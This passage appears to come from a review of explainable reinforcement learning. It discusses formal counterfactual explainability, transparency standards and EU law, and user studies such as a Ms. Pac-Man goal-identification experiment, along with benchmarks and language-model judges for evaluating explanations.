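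Their example is a simplified hiring system. In each round, an applicant applies with a gender and a field of work (accounting, sales or IT). At the same time, the recruiter chooses a preferred gender and field. The applicant gets an offer if both match. In one version, the applicant learns the recruiter's preference afterwards, and in the other she never does. Both sides have the same choices in each version, and those choices lead to the same offers.

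Suppose a woman applies for an IT job, but the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the first version, she knows afterwards that she would have got the offer if she had applied for sales. In the second, the recruiter could equally have wanted an accountant, or a man for IT, so she knows only that something about her application would have had to be different.

Finkbeiner and Siber call the stricter requirement *internal counterfactual explainability*, and write it as follows:

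□( ¬offer → ⋁ Kₐ( (α ∧ β) ◇→ₐ offer ) )

At every point in time (□), if applicant a has no offer, there must be some pair of attributes α and β (⋁) for which she knows (Kₐ) that applying with them might have led to an offer (◇→ₐ). She knows something if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to her so far. Applying with α and β might have led to an offer if she gets one in at least one of the runs where she has those attributes and that otherwise differ as little as possible from what happened.

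Changing who has to know what produces other requirements.

| Requirement | What someone must know after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Internal | The applicant knows which attributes of her own would have led to an offer |
| Weak | The applicant knows that some attributes of her own would have done so |
| General | The applicant knows of a change that would have done so, on her side or the recruiter's |
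| External | The recruiter knows which attributes of the applicant would have done so |

If the recruiter wants an accountant and the applicant cannot qualify as one, a system can meet the general requirement but not the internal one. The applicant knows that she would have got the job if the recruiter had been looking for someone in IT, but she could have done nothing herself to get it. Designers can also rule out hypothetical changes to the applicant's gender, which makes the internal requirement harder to meet.

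The same reasoning applies to a robot. Suppose the delivery robot takes the long corridor if it detects scraping or if a second robot has reported chairs. A clerk who can observe neither signal knows that something made the robot turn, but not what. A light showing which signal came in would let the clerk find out.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check such requirements for any system with a finite number of states, but the worst-case computing time grows extremely fast as more statements about knowledge and hypothetical changes are nested. The hiring requirements nest only a few such statements, but practical tools were still only planned in 2025. A policy that works from camera images also has a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to check this way.

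The logic also assumes an ideal observer who knows all the system's rules, remembers every observation and draws every conclusion. For this observer, being able to observe the noise and the other facts that the thousand-leaf tree tests is enough, however long the tree is. The sentence about chairs counts only as a signal, so if the display shows it after every turn into the long corridor, it adds nothing to what the observer could learn from the turn itself. The definition can therefore show that the information for an explanation is available, but not that a real person could use it.

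### Faithful, complete, brief and useful to everyone

The printout and the sentence fail for opposite reasons, which suggests that no explanation can be faithful, complete, brief and useful to everyone at once. The argument needs five premises:

1. A faithful and complete explanation of a policy must distinguish all the cases that the policy treats differently.
2. Some policies have too many such cases for a brief description.
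3. People have limited time and attention, so a long explanation will not help all of them.
4. People know and need different things, so what helps one person may not help another.
5. An explanation is a single message, the same for everyone.

The first premise follows from the meaning of the words, and the second has a mathematical basis. A policy that chooses between two corridors in 1,000 situations is one of 2^1000 possible policies. Messages of 200 bits, about the information in a long sentence, can distinguish at most 2^200 of them, so nearly all have no description that short. But training doesn't pick policies at random, and whether a particular policy has a short description is an empirical question. Two rules were enough to describe a policy for Mountain Car, while the transition trees for the Evade benchmark had 14,003 nodes.

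The third and fourth premises are also empirical, and the user studies support them. Experienced Minecraft players, for example, were slower with explanations, while novices gained from short ones. But the fourth premise also follows from one definition of an explanation, without any experiments. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal by Halpern and colleagues that an explanation is a fact the listener doesn't know for certain and that would, if true, be an actual cause of what happened. Under this definition, a fact can't explain anything to someone who already knows it. In the paper's example, a man with lung problems lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the incinerator's particles do to the lungs, and someone who already knows about the particles needs to hear where he lives.

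The fifth premise is a design choice. A robot can give a short answer first and add detail on request, as Langley and colleagues propose. The argument therefore rules out giving everyone the same message, but one system could still give different people different answers.

It also depends on the policy being complicated. For a robot without a microphone, "It takes the short corridor while it estimates the blockage rate at less than 25%" is a brief, faithful and complete description of the choice at the junction. People may still disagree about what a complete explanation includes. Krajna and colleagues want explanations to take account of attitudes to risk. The robot chooses an average return of 4.4 over a certain 4.0 because it maximizes only the average. A worker who would rather have the certain 4.0 than risk −2 could accept every figure and still think the robot had chosen wrongly.

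A brief explanation doesn't have to be false. "I heard scraping, so I'm taking the long corridor" is true and shorter than the sentence about chairs. It leaves out the 43%, the 25% threshold and the lengths of the corridors, but many listeners don't need them. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) accepts such omissions because it requires only the information that the recipient asks for.

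Completeness is thus easier and less risky to give up than faithfulness, because a listener can ask for missing information but has no cause to question a false reason. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), users can judge how easily they understand an explanation, but judging its fidelity is a task for developers, who know the system's internal processes. This is optimistic for a neural network, because its developers may know every weight without knowing why it chose the long corridor.

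### Four fields, four sets of answers

At the 2024 seminar, groups from four fields answered the same questions about explaining sequential decisions. The table condenses their answers from the report by Baier and colleagues.

| Field | What to explain | What an explanation should draw on | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan, the planning algorithm and the model of the task | Contrasts with other plans, parts of the model, simplifications | People understand it and can act on it, and it is correct and complete |
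| Robotics | States, beliefs, actions, plans and failures, including faulty sensors and motors | Whether anyone asked, the robot's limits, the available means of communication | It is accurate and coherent, and comes when someone needs it |
| Reinforcement learning | Decisions, trajectories, policies, influential training data and the MDP | Existing XAI methods, such as counterfactuals and summaries | It is faithful and robust, and improves people's performance and mental models |
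| Cognitive science | Past, present and possible future states, and changing goals | The user's goal, task, context and role | It is faithful and comprehensible, and doesn't take too much mental effort |

If the delivery robot got stuck behind the chairs, a planning researcher might explain why the route was the best one according to the robot's model. A roboticist would also want to know whether a wheel had jammed or the microphone had missed a noise. A reinforcement-learning researcher might look at the action values and the training runs, and a cognitive scientist would first ask who wanted the explanation and what for.

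All four groups wanted to explain both the decisions and the algorithm behind them. Only the cognitive science group did not discuss explaining the environment, apart from an interest in modelling users. The discussions were informal and the groups were small (the planning group had seven members), so the table shows what those researchers thought important, not a settled position of each field.

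The organisers combined the answers into a statement that every aspect of a decision sequence can be the focus of an explanation. This covers all four fields but rules out almost nothing, so it cannot help anyone choose between two explanations.

### Why the definitions stay apart

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Krajna and colleagues use *explainability* for a technical understanding of how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, and *interpretability* for presenting results in terms that people understand. They cite Roscher and colleagues, who instead include the human audience in explainability. They also cite Rudin, who calls a model interpretable if it is designed to be understandable, and uses explainability for methods applied to a model afterwards.

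The definitions also concern different kinds of system. A planning program has a written model of its task, so a researcher can look for the part of the model that a user has misunderstood. With a trained network, the researcher can examine only weights and behaviour. In their AAAI overview, Baier and colleagues argue that none of the methods they discuss is limited in principle to one field. They attribute each field's choice of problems to the information available to its systems and to what its practitioners find pressing. For example, a thousand-step plan is hard to communicate, but researchers have worked on that problem much more for learned policies than for plans.

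Researchers also have different audiences and goals in mind. Krajna and colleagues list four uses of explanations: justifying a decision, finding faults, improving a system and learning something new from it. A decision tree with a thousand leaves is useful for finding faults because a verification program can check every leaf, but it is a poor way to justify a late delivery to a customer. Puiutta and Veith wrote their definition for non-experts, yet only five of the thirteen methods they reviewed had been evaluated for user satisfaction or usefulness.

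Each field also came to the subject by a different route. Reinforcement-learning researchers adapted methods for explaining classifiers to policy networks. Explanation in planning goes back partly to work on adapting old plans to new problems, in which a plan came with an account of why it was valid. Roboticists work with machines that can convey an intention through movement alone. According to Miller, most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He thinks this is risky because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

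Baier and colleagues think the division into subfields has driven progress within each but hindered the exchange of ideas. A shared vocabulary would remove the confusion over words, but the other differences are likely to remain because a safety officer and a clerk need different things from the same robot. Even without one, papers would be easier to compare if each stated what it explains, to whom and for what purpose.

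### A transparency standard that a machine can fail

Researchers can work with several definitions, but a manufacturer needs to know whether a machine meets the requirements. Ethical guidelines are little help with this. *IEEE P7001* (2021), which describes a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI guidelines included transparency. But the standard's working group found that these guidelines define the term vaguely and in different ways.

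The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from an autonomous system, or its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and meaningful to the person who receives it. Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The draft has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups, and the paper gives examples of what each group may need.

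| Group | What the group may need |
|---|---|
| Users | An answer to "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, to "what would you do if I fell down?" |
| The public and bystanders | A machine that nobody is likely to mistake for anything else, then warnings and details of the data it records |
| Safety certifiers | Documents on how the designer tested the system and, at higher levels, source code and test materials |
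| Accident investigators | The events before an accident and, ideally, the system's internal decisions, as an aircraft's flight recorder would preserve them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The findings of investigators, and evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risks |

Several of these needs concern behaviour over time. A recorder lets an investigator reconstruct a trajectory, and a "what would you do if" question is about how the policy would act in situations that haven't happened yet. For systems that learn, certifiers may also need to know where the training data came from.

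The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, was approved in December 2021 and published the following March (IEEE, 2022). The standard is still active. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group of stakeholders, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

A machine can fail this standard because each level above 0 in the draft is a requirement, and an assessor checks whether the machine demonstrably has the required property. For example, a delivery robot that keeps no log could not give an accident investigator a record of its decisions. The working group deliberately set requirements beyond current good practice, so it expected that designers would have to improve their systems.

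The assessor checks whether a property is present, not how many people understand the robot better as a result. A "why" button that displayed the sentence about chairs might pass a quick inspection. It should fail, because the draft requires information to be neither false nor deceptive. To fail it, though, the assessor would first have to discover that the robot had heard only a noise.

### Guidance, principles and legal duties

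In September 2025, two international standards bodies jointly published the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which describes methods for meeting stakeholders' explainability objectives for machine-learning models and AI systems. Its scope, as listed in Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), includes guidance on which methods suit which objectives throughout a system's life cycle. This guidance is relevant to a robot whose policy changes after it goes into service, although the scope does not single out systems that act over time. A developer can use the guidance to choose a method, but the scope mentions no threshold that a robot must meet.

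NIST, the US standards institute, set out four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its explanations should be meaningful to their recipients, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. Treating meaning and accuracy separately suits the two test cases well, because the accurate printout is not meaningful to most people and the sentence they can understand is inaccurate. The fourth principle matters most over time, because a robot may run into something its model leaves out, such as the locked fire door. NIST set no pass mark for any of the principles.

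European law goes further and creates duties. Puiutta and Veith quote the EU's data protection regulation, in effect since May 2018, which mentions an explanation of automated decisions. However, the quoted passage comes from a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, one of two articles on the subject, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must cover, among other things, its known limitations, any changes the provider planned in advance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. An authority can easily establish that instructions are missing, but it has to judge whether a system is "sufficiently transparent". The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27,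 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that made it, if the decision rests on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recruitment is one of the listed uses, so a rejected job applicant might have this right, but the recipient of a late parcel would not. The applicant could ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An employer that refused to answer would break the rule, but whether an answer was clear and meaningful enough would again be a matter of judgement. The article does not expressly require the employer to tell her what she could have done differently, so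 an employer might comply with it and still not meet Finkbeiner and Siber's internal requirement.

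## How explanations are tested, and what the tests found

An assessor can check that a delivery robot has a "why" button by pressing it, but needs an experiment to find out whether the answers help anyone. Researchers use three broad kinds of experiment.

Some tests need no people, such as measuring how closely a copy of the robot's policy matches the original. Other tests give people a stand-in task, such as predicting the turns of a simulated robot on a website. A test in real use would put the explanations on the robot's display for a month and record, for instance, how often clerks call the engineer about a robot that is working normally.

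Tests without people are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but a copy with a fidelity of 0.94 may still be too long for anyone to read. Stand-in tasks involve people, but usually people with nothing at stake. Tests in real use come closest to measuring what matters, but they are slow, and if the engineer has a month with few problems, the explanations may not be the cause. Most of the evidence on sequential decisions comes from tests without people or with stand-in tasks. Even the intensive-care doctors prescribed for cases on a computer. The test of the self-driving car on the private track came closer to real use than most.

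Baier and colleagues report that the seminar group on evaluation divided tests slightly differently, into tests with people, tests that use human data or models of people, and measurements of a method's objective properties, such as its speed. For the second kind, researchers could collect a large set of human judgements once and reuse it for years.

The group also pointed out that users often don't know what a good solution looks like. Its example was move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which at first seemed a mistake and later turned out to be brilliant. A test that scored explanations by their agreement with expert opinion at the time would have given a correct explanation of that move a low score.

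### How many papers test their explanations on people

The usual figure for how many papers on explainable reinforcement learning include user studies comes from a 2024 version of the survey by Milani and colleagues. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey's finding that only 16 of 74 papers, or 22%, did so. In a newer and larger count by Saulières, 55 of 238 papers, or 23%, tested the proposed method on users. The surveys chose their papers differently and probably overlap, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that user studies have become more common.

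The share seems to be far lower in explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched the Scopus database and scored 253 papers that contained terms such as "human-subject" or "interview". Those that gave evidence from a human evaluation made up only 0.7% of all the explainable AI papers in the database. A keyword search misses studies that describe their participants in other words, so the true share may be higher.

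Researchers have practical reasons to leave people out of their tests. A program can calculate fidelity in seconds. In the earlier version of their survey, Milani and colleagues say that an explanation's relevance to its audience and the cognitive load it imposes are invaluable measures but hard to obtain.

A user study may also measure the wrong thing. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers who do recruit participants commonly ask only for their opinions, such as how well they think they understood. They want researchers to measure *actionability*, which they define as the ability of an explanation to affect or change human behaviour.

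Taken literally, this definition includes harmful changes. A display that wrongly reports a blockage would be actionable if it sent a clerk to move chairs that aren't there. Gyevnar and Towers guard against this by asking researchers to state first what the explanation is for and who will use it. Researchers then have to measure whether behaviour changed in the intended direction.

### Five objective measures and how to beat them

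Gyevnar and Towers describe several measures for finding faults in an agent (debugging) and working with it (teaming). The table applies five of these measures to the delivery robot with a microphone.

| Measure | What people have to do | What it rewards | How to score well without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict which corridor the robot will take | Explanations of the immediate choice | Always answer "short", which is right on 72% of runs |
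| Goal | Pick the robot's goal from a list | Explanations of long-term aims | Rule out the goals that seem absurd |
| Sub-goal | Say whether it is now heading for the office, the charger or the loading bay | Explanations of the next stretch of behaviour | Guess what the researchers would consider sensible |
| Counterfactual | Find a change that would make it turn the other way | Explanations of what the choice depends on | Read the answer off a counterfactual explanation |
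| Team performance | Get parcels delivered together with the robot | Explanations that help people coordinate | Be good at the job already |

A test that asks people to predict the agent's next action is easy to set up, because researchers only need to look up what the policy does. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who can predict each of them may still not know what they are for. The test also restricts what an explanation may contain, because naming the next action would give the answer away. Researchers have to leave that action out, even if it is the most useful thing to tell a clerk.

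A test of whether people can identify an agent's goal also has a clear correct answer if the researchers train several agents on different rewards. The participant sees an explanation of one agent and picks its goal from a list. The explanation must not state the goal.

Sub-goals would suit long tasks better, since a developer often wants to know what an agent is trying to do over the next few steps. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label the states by hand, and a participant who thinks like the researchers will then score well even if the agent does not do what the labels imply.

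In a counterfactual test, people choose from several altered states or edit the state themselves. Checking that a change reverses the decision is simple, but checking that it is the smallest such change takes a lot of computation and requires a common scale for comparing changes. For example, the robot without a microphone would switch to the long corridor if that corridor were one step shorter, or if the blockage rate rose from 20% to 26%, but the robot's policy does not determine which change is smaller.

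Team performance is the measure closest to practical use, but it reflects the explanation least directly. The experienced Minecraft players, for example, built quickly without any help from the display. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as two agents blocking each other or attempting the same job, though conflicts are hard to measure. The time people take is easy to record for any of these tasks, but it is noisy.

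Their remedy for guessing is to include a group that receives no explanation. The results can then be adjusted with a simple formula:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here p is the share of correct answers and g is the share that people would get right without understanding. If people know some answers and guess the rest, k is the share they know. If an office worker believes the display's sentence about chairs, they predict the robot correctly 76% of the time, while always answering "short" would be correct 72% of the time. This gives k = 0.04 / 0.28, or about 14%.

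### Which goal is this Ms. Pac-Man pursuing?

Towers and colleagues applied the goal measure using four agents that played the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The first earned +1 for every dot it ate. The second earned +1 for every energy pill it ate and every ghost it ate while a pill made the ghosts edible. The third earned +0.5 for every step it survived. The fourth lost 0.5 for every step it survived, so it learned to get itself killed, a goal few people would expect.

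The researchers recruited 100 people online from North America and the UK. Everyone saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each, so there were 400 answers per type. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Two of the explanations concerned the future. One was a video of what the agent had done from a similar moment in its training, and the other used temporal reward decomposition to describe, in text and a chart, the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps. The remaining two, a SARFA saliency map and a sentence naming the agent's next action, concerned only that action.

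| Explanation | Correct answers | Adjusted for guessing (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 37% |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 13% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 5% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | −3% |

Only the video helped people identify all four goals more accurately than guessing, with accuracy ranging from about 40% to 69%. Even so, people who saw videos of the dot-eating agent mistook it for the agent that hunts pills and ghosts more often (46 answers) than they identified it correctly (41). Both agents spend much of their time eating things in a maze, so their play overlaps.

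The apparent modest success of the reward forecast, at 34.9% accuracy, comes mostly from one goal. People identified the agent whose goal was to die in 50.5% of cases, and their accuracy for the other three goals averaged only about 30%. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the forecast was enough to identify it. To tell the others apart, people had to work out which goal would produce a given size and frequency of positive rewards.

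A rough calculation suggests that people got little from the forecast besides the sign. An accuracy of 50.5% corresponds to a k of 34%, so the calculation assumes that people noticed the sign in 34% of their answers and otherwise guessed. For the other three goals, noticing a plus sign rules out one option and leaves a one-in-three guess. The expected accuracy for those goals is then 0.34 × 33.3% + 0.66 × 25% = 27.8%, and the average over all four goals is 33.5%, only 1.4 percentage points below the actual result.

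The sentence naming the next action has a similar weakness. People who saw it correctly identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time and the other goals about 23% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, whatever the agent's goal, so they would have been right fairly often about the surviving agent anyway. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive or eat dots.

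With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent whose goal was to die, the most common answer was eating dots (37 of 100 answers). This is what one would expect if people assume that whatever the map highlights is the agent's goal. But a dot's position may strongly affect the network's choice even if the agent's goal is not to eat it.

In another test, SARFA's maps had helped chess players solve puzzles. SARFA was designed to explain a single move, which suits a puzzle with one best move. The choice of measure can therefore decide which method scores best. If participants had to predict the next action instead of the goal, the sentence that names that action would score close to 100%.

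### Confidence without accuracy

After every answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They also rated each type of explanation after finishing its four questions. The second and third columns below combine the answers marked "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
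|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the sentence about the next action, people felt confident more than half the time, but their confident answers were hardly more accurate than guessing.

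Self-rated understanding was no better as a guide to accuracy. People thought they had understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, yet it led to the second-highest number of correct answers.

People who read "the agent will move left" may be right to feel that they understand the sentence, but wrong to assume that they also understand why the agent moves left. A general question about how well the explanation helped doesn't separate understanding the sentence from understanding the reason for the move.

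### How far the result reaches

The study used one game, with agents whose goals partly overlapped. Towers and colleagues noticed that the agents sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly, which would mislead even an attentive participant. Four questions per explanation are too few to judge any individual. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Participants answered comprehension questions at the start but had no attention checks later.

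The researchers were interested in debugging, but their participants were crowdworkers. This probably affected the results for the reward forecast most, because understanding it requires some idea of what a reward is and how an agent learns from it. Developers have that knowledge and might do considerably better. Their results may not improve as much with the saliency maps, since Atrey and colleagues found that even researchers had drawn unsupported conclusions from them.

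The study had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as the baseline instead, and compared with that description, the video added 24 percentage points. This gain may not come from choosing a similar moment, though. The video lets people watch the agent play, and an ordinary recording might have worked just as well.

The numbers are therefore poor estimates of how well these methods would work elsewhere. The gap between confidence and accuracy is more robust, because it appeared within the same group of people answering the same questions.

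### Does the pattern repeat?

Towers and colleagues name two earlier studies that asked about long-term aims, and argue that both also found low accuracy and high confidence.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues combined a local explanation, reward-decomposition bars, with a global one, a HIGHLIGHTS summary. Four groups saw both explanations, only the bars, only the summary, or neither. The groups without the summary saw frequently visited states instead.

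In the first experiment, participants had to work out what simulated cars cared about most. The cars differed only in their rewards.

| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Keeping to the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The second experiment used three Ms. Pac-Man agents that preferred normal pills, power pills or edible ghosts. The bars helped people identify the agents' priorities in both experiments, and generally helped more than the summaries, which helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding the summary to the bars was useful mainly when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

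These results are more encouraging than the 34.9% for the reward forecast, although both explanations are about rewards. This is probably because each bar is labelled with the source of its reward. A tall bar labelled "change lane" makes the priority almost explicit, whereas a forecast of +1 in three steps could mean a dot, a pill or a ghost. The two studies don't contradict each other, because an explanation can raise accuracy significantly and still leave many people wrong.

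Two features of the design favoured the bars, or at least make the comparison harder to interpret. First, the Ms. Pac-Man maze contains so many normal pills that the rewards alone didn't show what an agent preferred, so Septon and colleagues determined the right answers by watching the agents' actions and Q-values over several games. The bars display those same Q-values. Second, people with bars saw still images, while people without them saw short videos.

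Huber, Demmler and colleagues tested altered game images in *GANterfactual-RL*. In their example, an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not recognise the path. An altered image without the ghost, in which the agent takes the shortest path, supports the first explanation.

An earlier method of this kind produced images that helped people spot a Space Invaders agent that could not see a certain object in the game. That test was easier because the images only had to leave the object unchanged while other things moved around. Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether such images also convey a strategy, so they trained one agent on the normal score, one to eat power pills and one to avoid dying. They removed the score and the remaining lives from the pictures because these would have revealed which agent was doing well.

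Participants had to name the two things that mattered most in each agent's strategy and choose an agent for a purpose, such as surviving or collecting points. Despite the low satisfaction mentioned earlier, the images helped people understand the strategies, but did not make them better at choosing an agent, even though that choice should follow from the strategy. Someone may learn that an agent avoids ghosts without learning how well it avoids them.

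A smaller study found the same mismatch between results and opinions in a different setting. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used two kinds of summary to answer questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks. They answered better with the new kind but showed only a limited preference for it. The paper suggests that the older kind, which has a separate flowchart for each agent, may have felt more familiar.

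In several studies, people's ratings of the explanations did not match how well they performed. Low accuracy was a less consistent finding, and explanations that state the agent's goal seem to do better than those that leave people to infer it.

### When explanations made people play better

Another way to measure usefulness is to let people do the task themselves. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) did this with Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent play, with one type of explanation or none, and then played three more.

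The explanations describe an action by its effect on the game, for example that a move in column 4 gives control of the centre and makes three in a row. In a Connect 4 study of 75 people in five groups, players who received these explanations improved significantly more than those who received no explanation, only the action, or a comparison of action values.

Lunar Lander involves many rapid actions, and nearly all of them reduce the lander's speed or tilt, so a complete explanation of each step is very repetitive. Das and colleagues shortened it by dropping effects that didn't matter at that moment and merging repeated patterns, such as firing the left and right engines in turn over several steps. Among 105 people in seven groups, the short version led to significantly more improvement than the full explanation or none.

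The score was the average reward per action, calculated with the reward functions used to train the agents. In Lunar Lander, the effects named in the explanations also came from the reward function. People could therefore learn from the explanations what would earn them points, and a player could raise the average without landing more often.

People can also play better without understanding the agent. Control of the centre is good advice in Connect 4 whatever led the agent to choose column 4. The system retrieved a wrong explanation 13.9% of the time in that game, yet the people who used it improved about as much as those who always received the correct one. With only about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference. Improvement in play is a good test of teaching material, but this result suggests that it is not very sensitive to false reasons, which makes it a weak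 test of faithfulness.

### Shared platforms and the danger of a scoreboard

Each of these studies used its own agents, questions and scores, so nobody can say whether Septon's bars are better than Huber's images. Gyevnar and Towers call the lack of standard benchmarks a limitation of the whole field.

*XRL-Bench* (2024) is a software platform for testing explanations without people, with exchangeable environments, explanation methods and evaluators. With a few lines of code, researchers can load an environment, record an agent's behaviour, generate explanations and calculate their scores. They can then compare two methods on the same agent using the same measure, which removes one source of disagreement between papers, although the scores still cover only what a program can calculate.

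The seminar group on evaluation proposed something broader, an "xAI gym". For the delivery robot, it might work like this:

| Part of the gym | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | A simulated building with two corridors |
| Agent | The robot's trained policy |
| Probe or scenario | Chairs scrape while the robot is at the loading bay |
| Goal of the explanation | A clerk can predict the robot's arrival |
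| Explanation method | Sentences drawn from the robot's belief |
| Form of output | Text on a display |
| Ground truth | Recorded arrival times |
| Evaluation method | A prediction test and a questionnaire |

The gym would supply a few options for each part and let researchers add their own. Stating the explanation's goal as a separate part is an improvement, because it would have made clear that a saliency map and a reward forecast serve different purposes. The gym would output a chart with several dimensions instead of a single number.

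The group worried that researchers would treat such a suite as a scoreboard, trying to raise their scores instead of learning about explanations. It believed that this had happened in other parts of AI and would be difficult to avoid. For example, if a leaderboard ranked methods by how well people predict the next action, the quickest way to the top would be to print that action, even though people given that explanation did barely better than guessing when they had to identify a goal.

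The group also recommended adopting practices from psychology, such as registering a study's hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In the Minecraft study, this would have meant deciding in advance how to divide experts from novices. Baier and colleagues add that researchers need more use cases from industry, and mention that a recent Airbus competition on explainable decision-making might help provide them.

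### Rubrics and language models as stand-in users

Recruiting people to test every new method is expensive, so the seminar's organisers suggested investigating language models as substitutes. The 2026 ORCAID paper by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues illustrates how this might work. It used six language models to compare ORCAID's rules with decision trees and with Cubist's rules for the same nine control tasks.

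The judges answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven came from an existing checklist for explanations in reinforcement learning, and eight were specific to rules and trees. A rubric described what deserved a 5, a 3 or a 1. For human comprehensibility, a 5 meant that a user could trace a decision in a few intuitive steps, and a 1 meant that the user would have to memorise many unintuitive steps. The judges had to justify each score and then name a winner. They didn't see the models' names or performance figures.

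On seven of the nine tasks, all six judges preferred ORCAID's rules to the decision trees. On the other two, the judges split evenly but gave the trees slightly higher average scores. A written rubric makes such ratings easier to repeat and criticise than a single question about clarity does.

It also makes the weaknesses easier to find. Several questions concern the number of regions or parameters, so part of the score measures length. ORCAID's rules for a swinging pendulum took about a dozen lines, while the tree took more than 200. Other questions ask about things nobody can establish by reading, such as how easily someone could diagnose a failure. A researcher could instead give people a failure to diagnose and time them. The instructions also presented ORCAID as "Model A" and its rival as "Model B", so any tendency to favour the first option would have helped ORCAID.

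Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the language-model judges agree with people. In the study of execution traces by Vineis and colleagues, the language-model judge was much more lenient than a person, which is discouraging. That judge assessed faithfulness better when it could consult a structured report, so language models may be more useful for checking an explanation against a record than for predicting how people will receive it.

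A language model could also take a prediction test in place of a person. This would produce objective answers instead of ratings, but the model might be too good at the task. It can process a decision tree with a thousand leaves and interpret a negative reward, so it could pass the test with explanations that are too long or technical for an office worker.

Towers and colleagues have published the anonymised survey results from the Ms. Pac-Man study, so researchers could check this by giving a language model the same questions and comparing its answers with the 1,600 that people gave. A model that identified every goal correctly would be unsuitable, because a stand-in has to make the same mistakes as people, such as concluding from a saliency map that an agent trying to die wants to eat dots.
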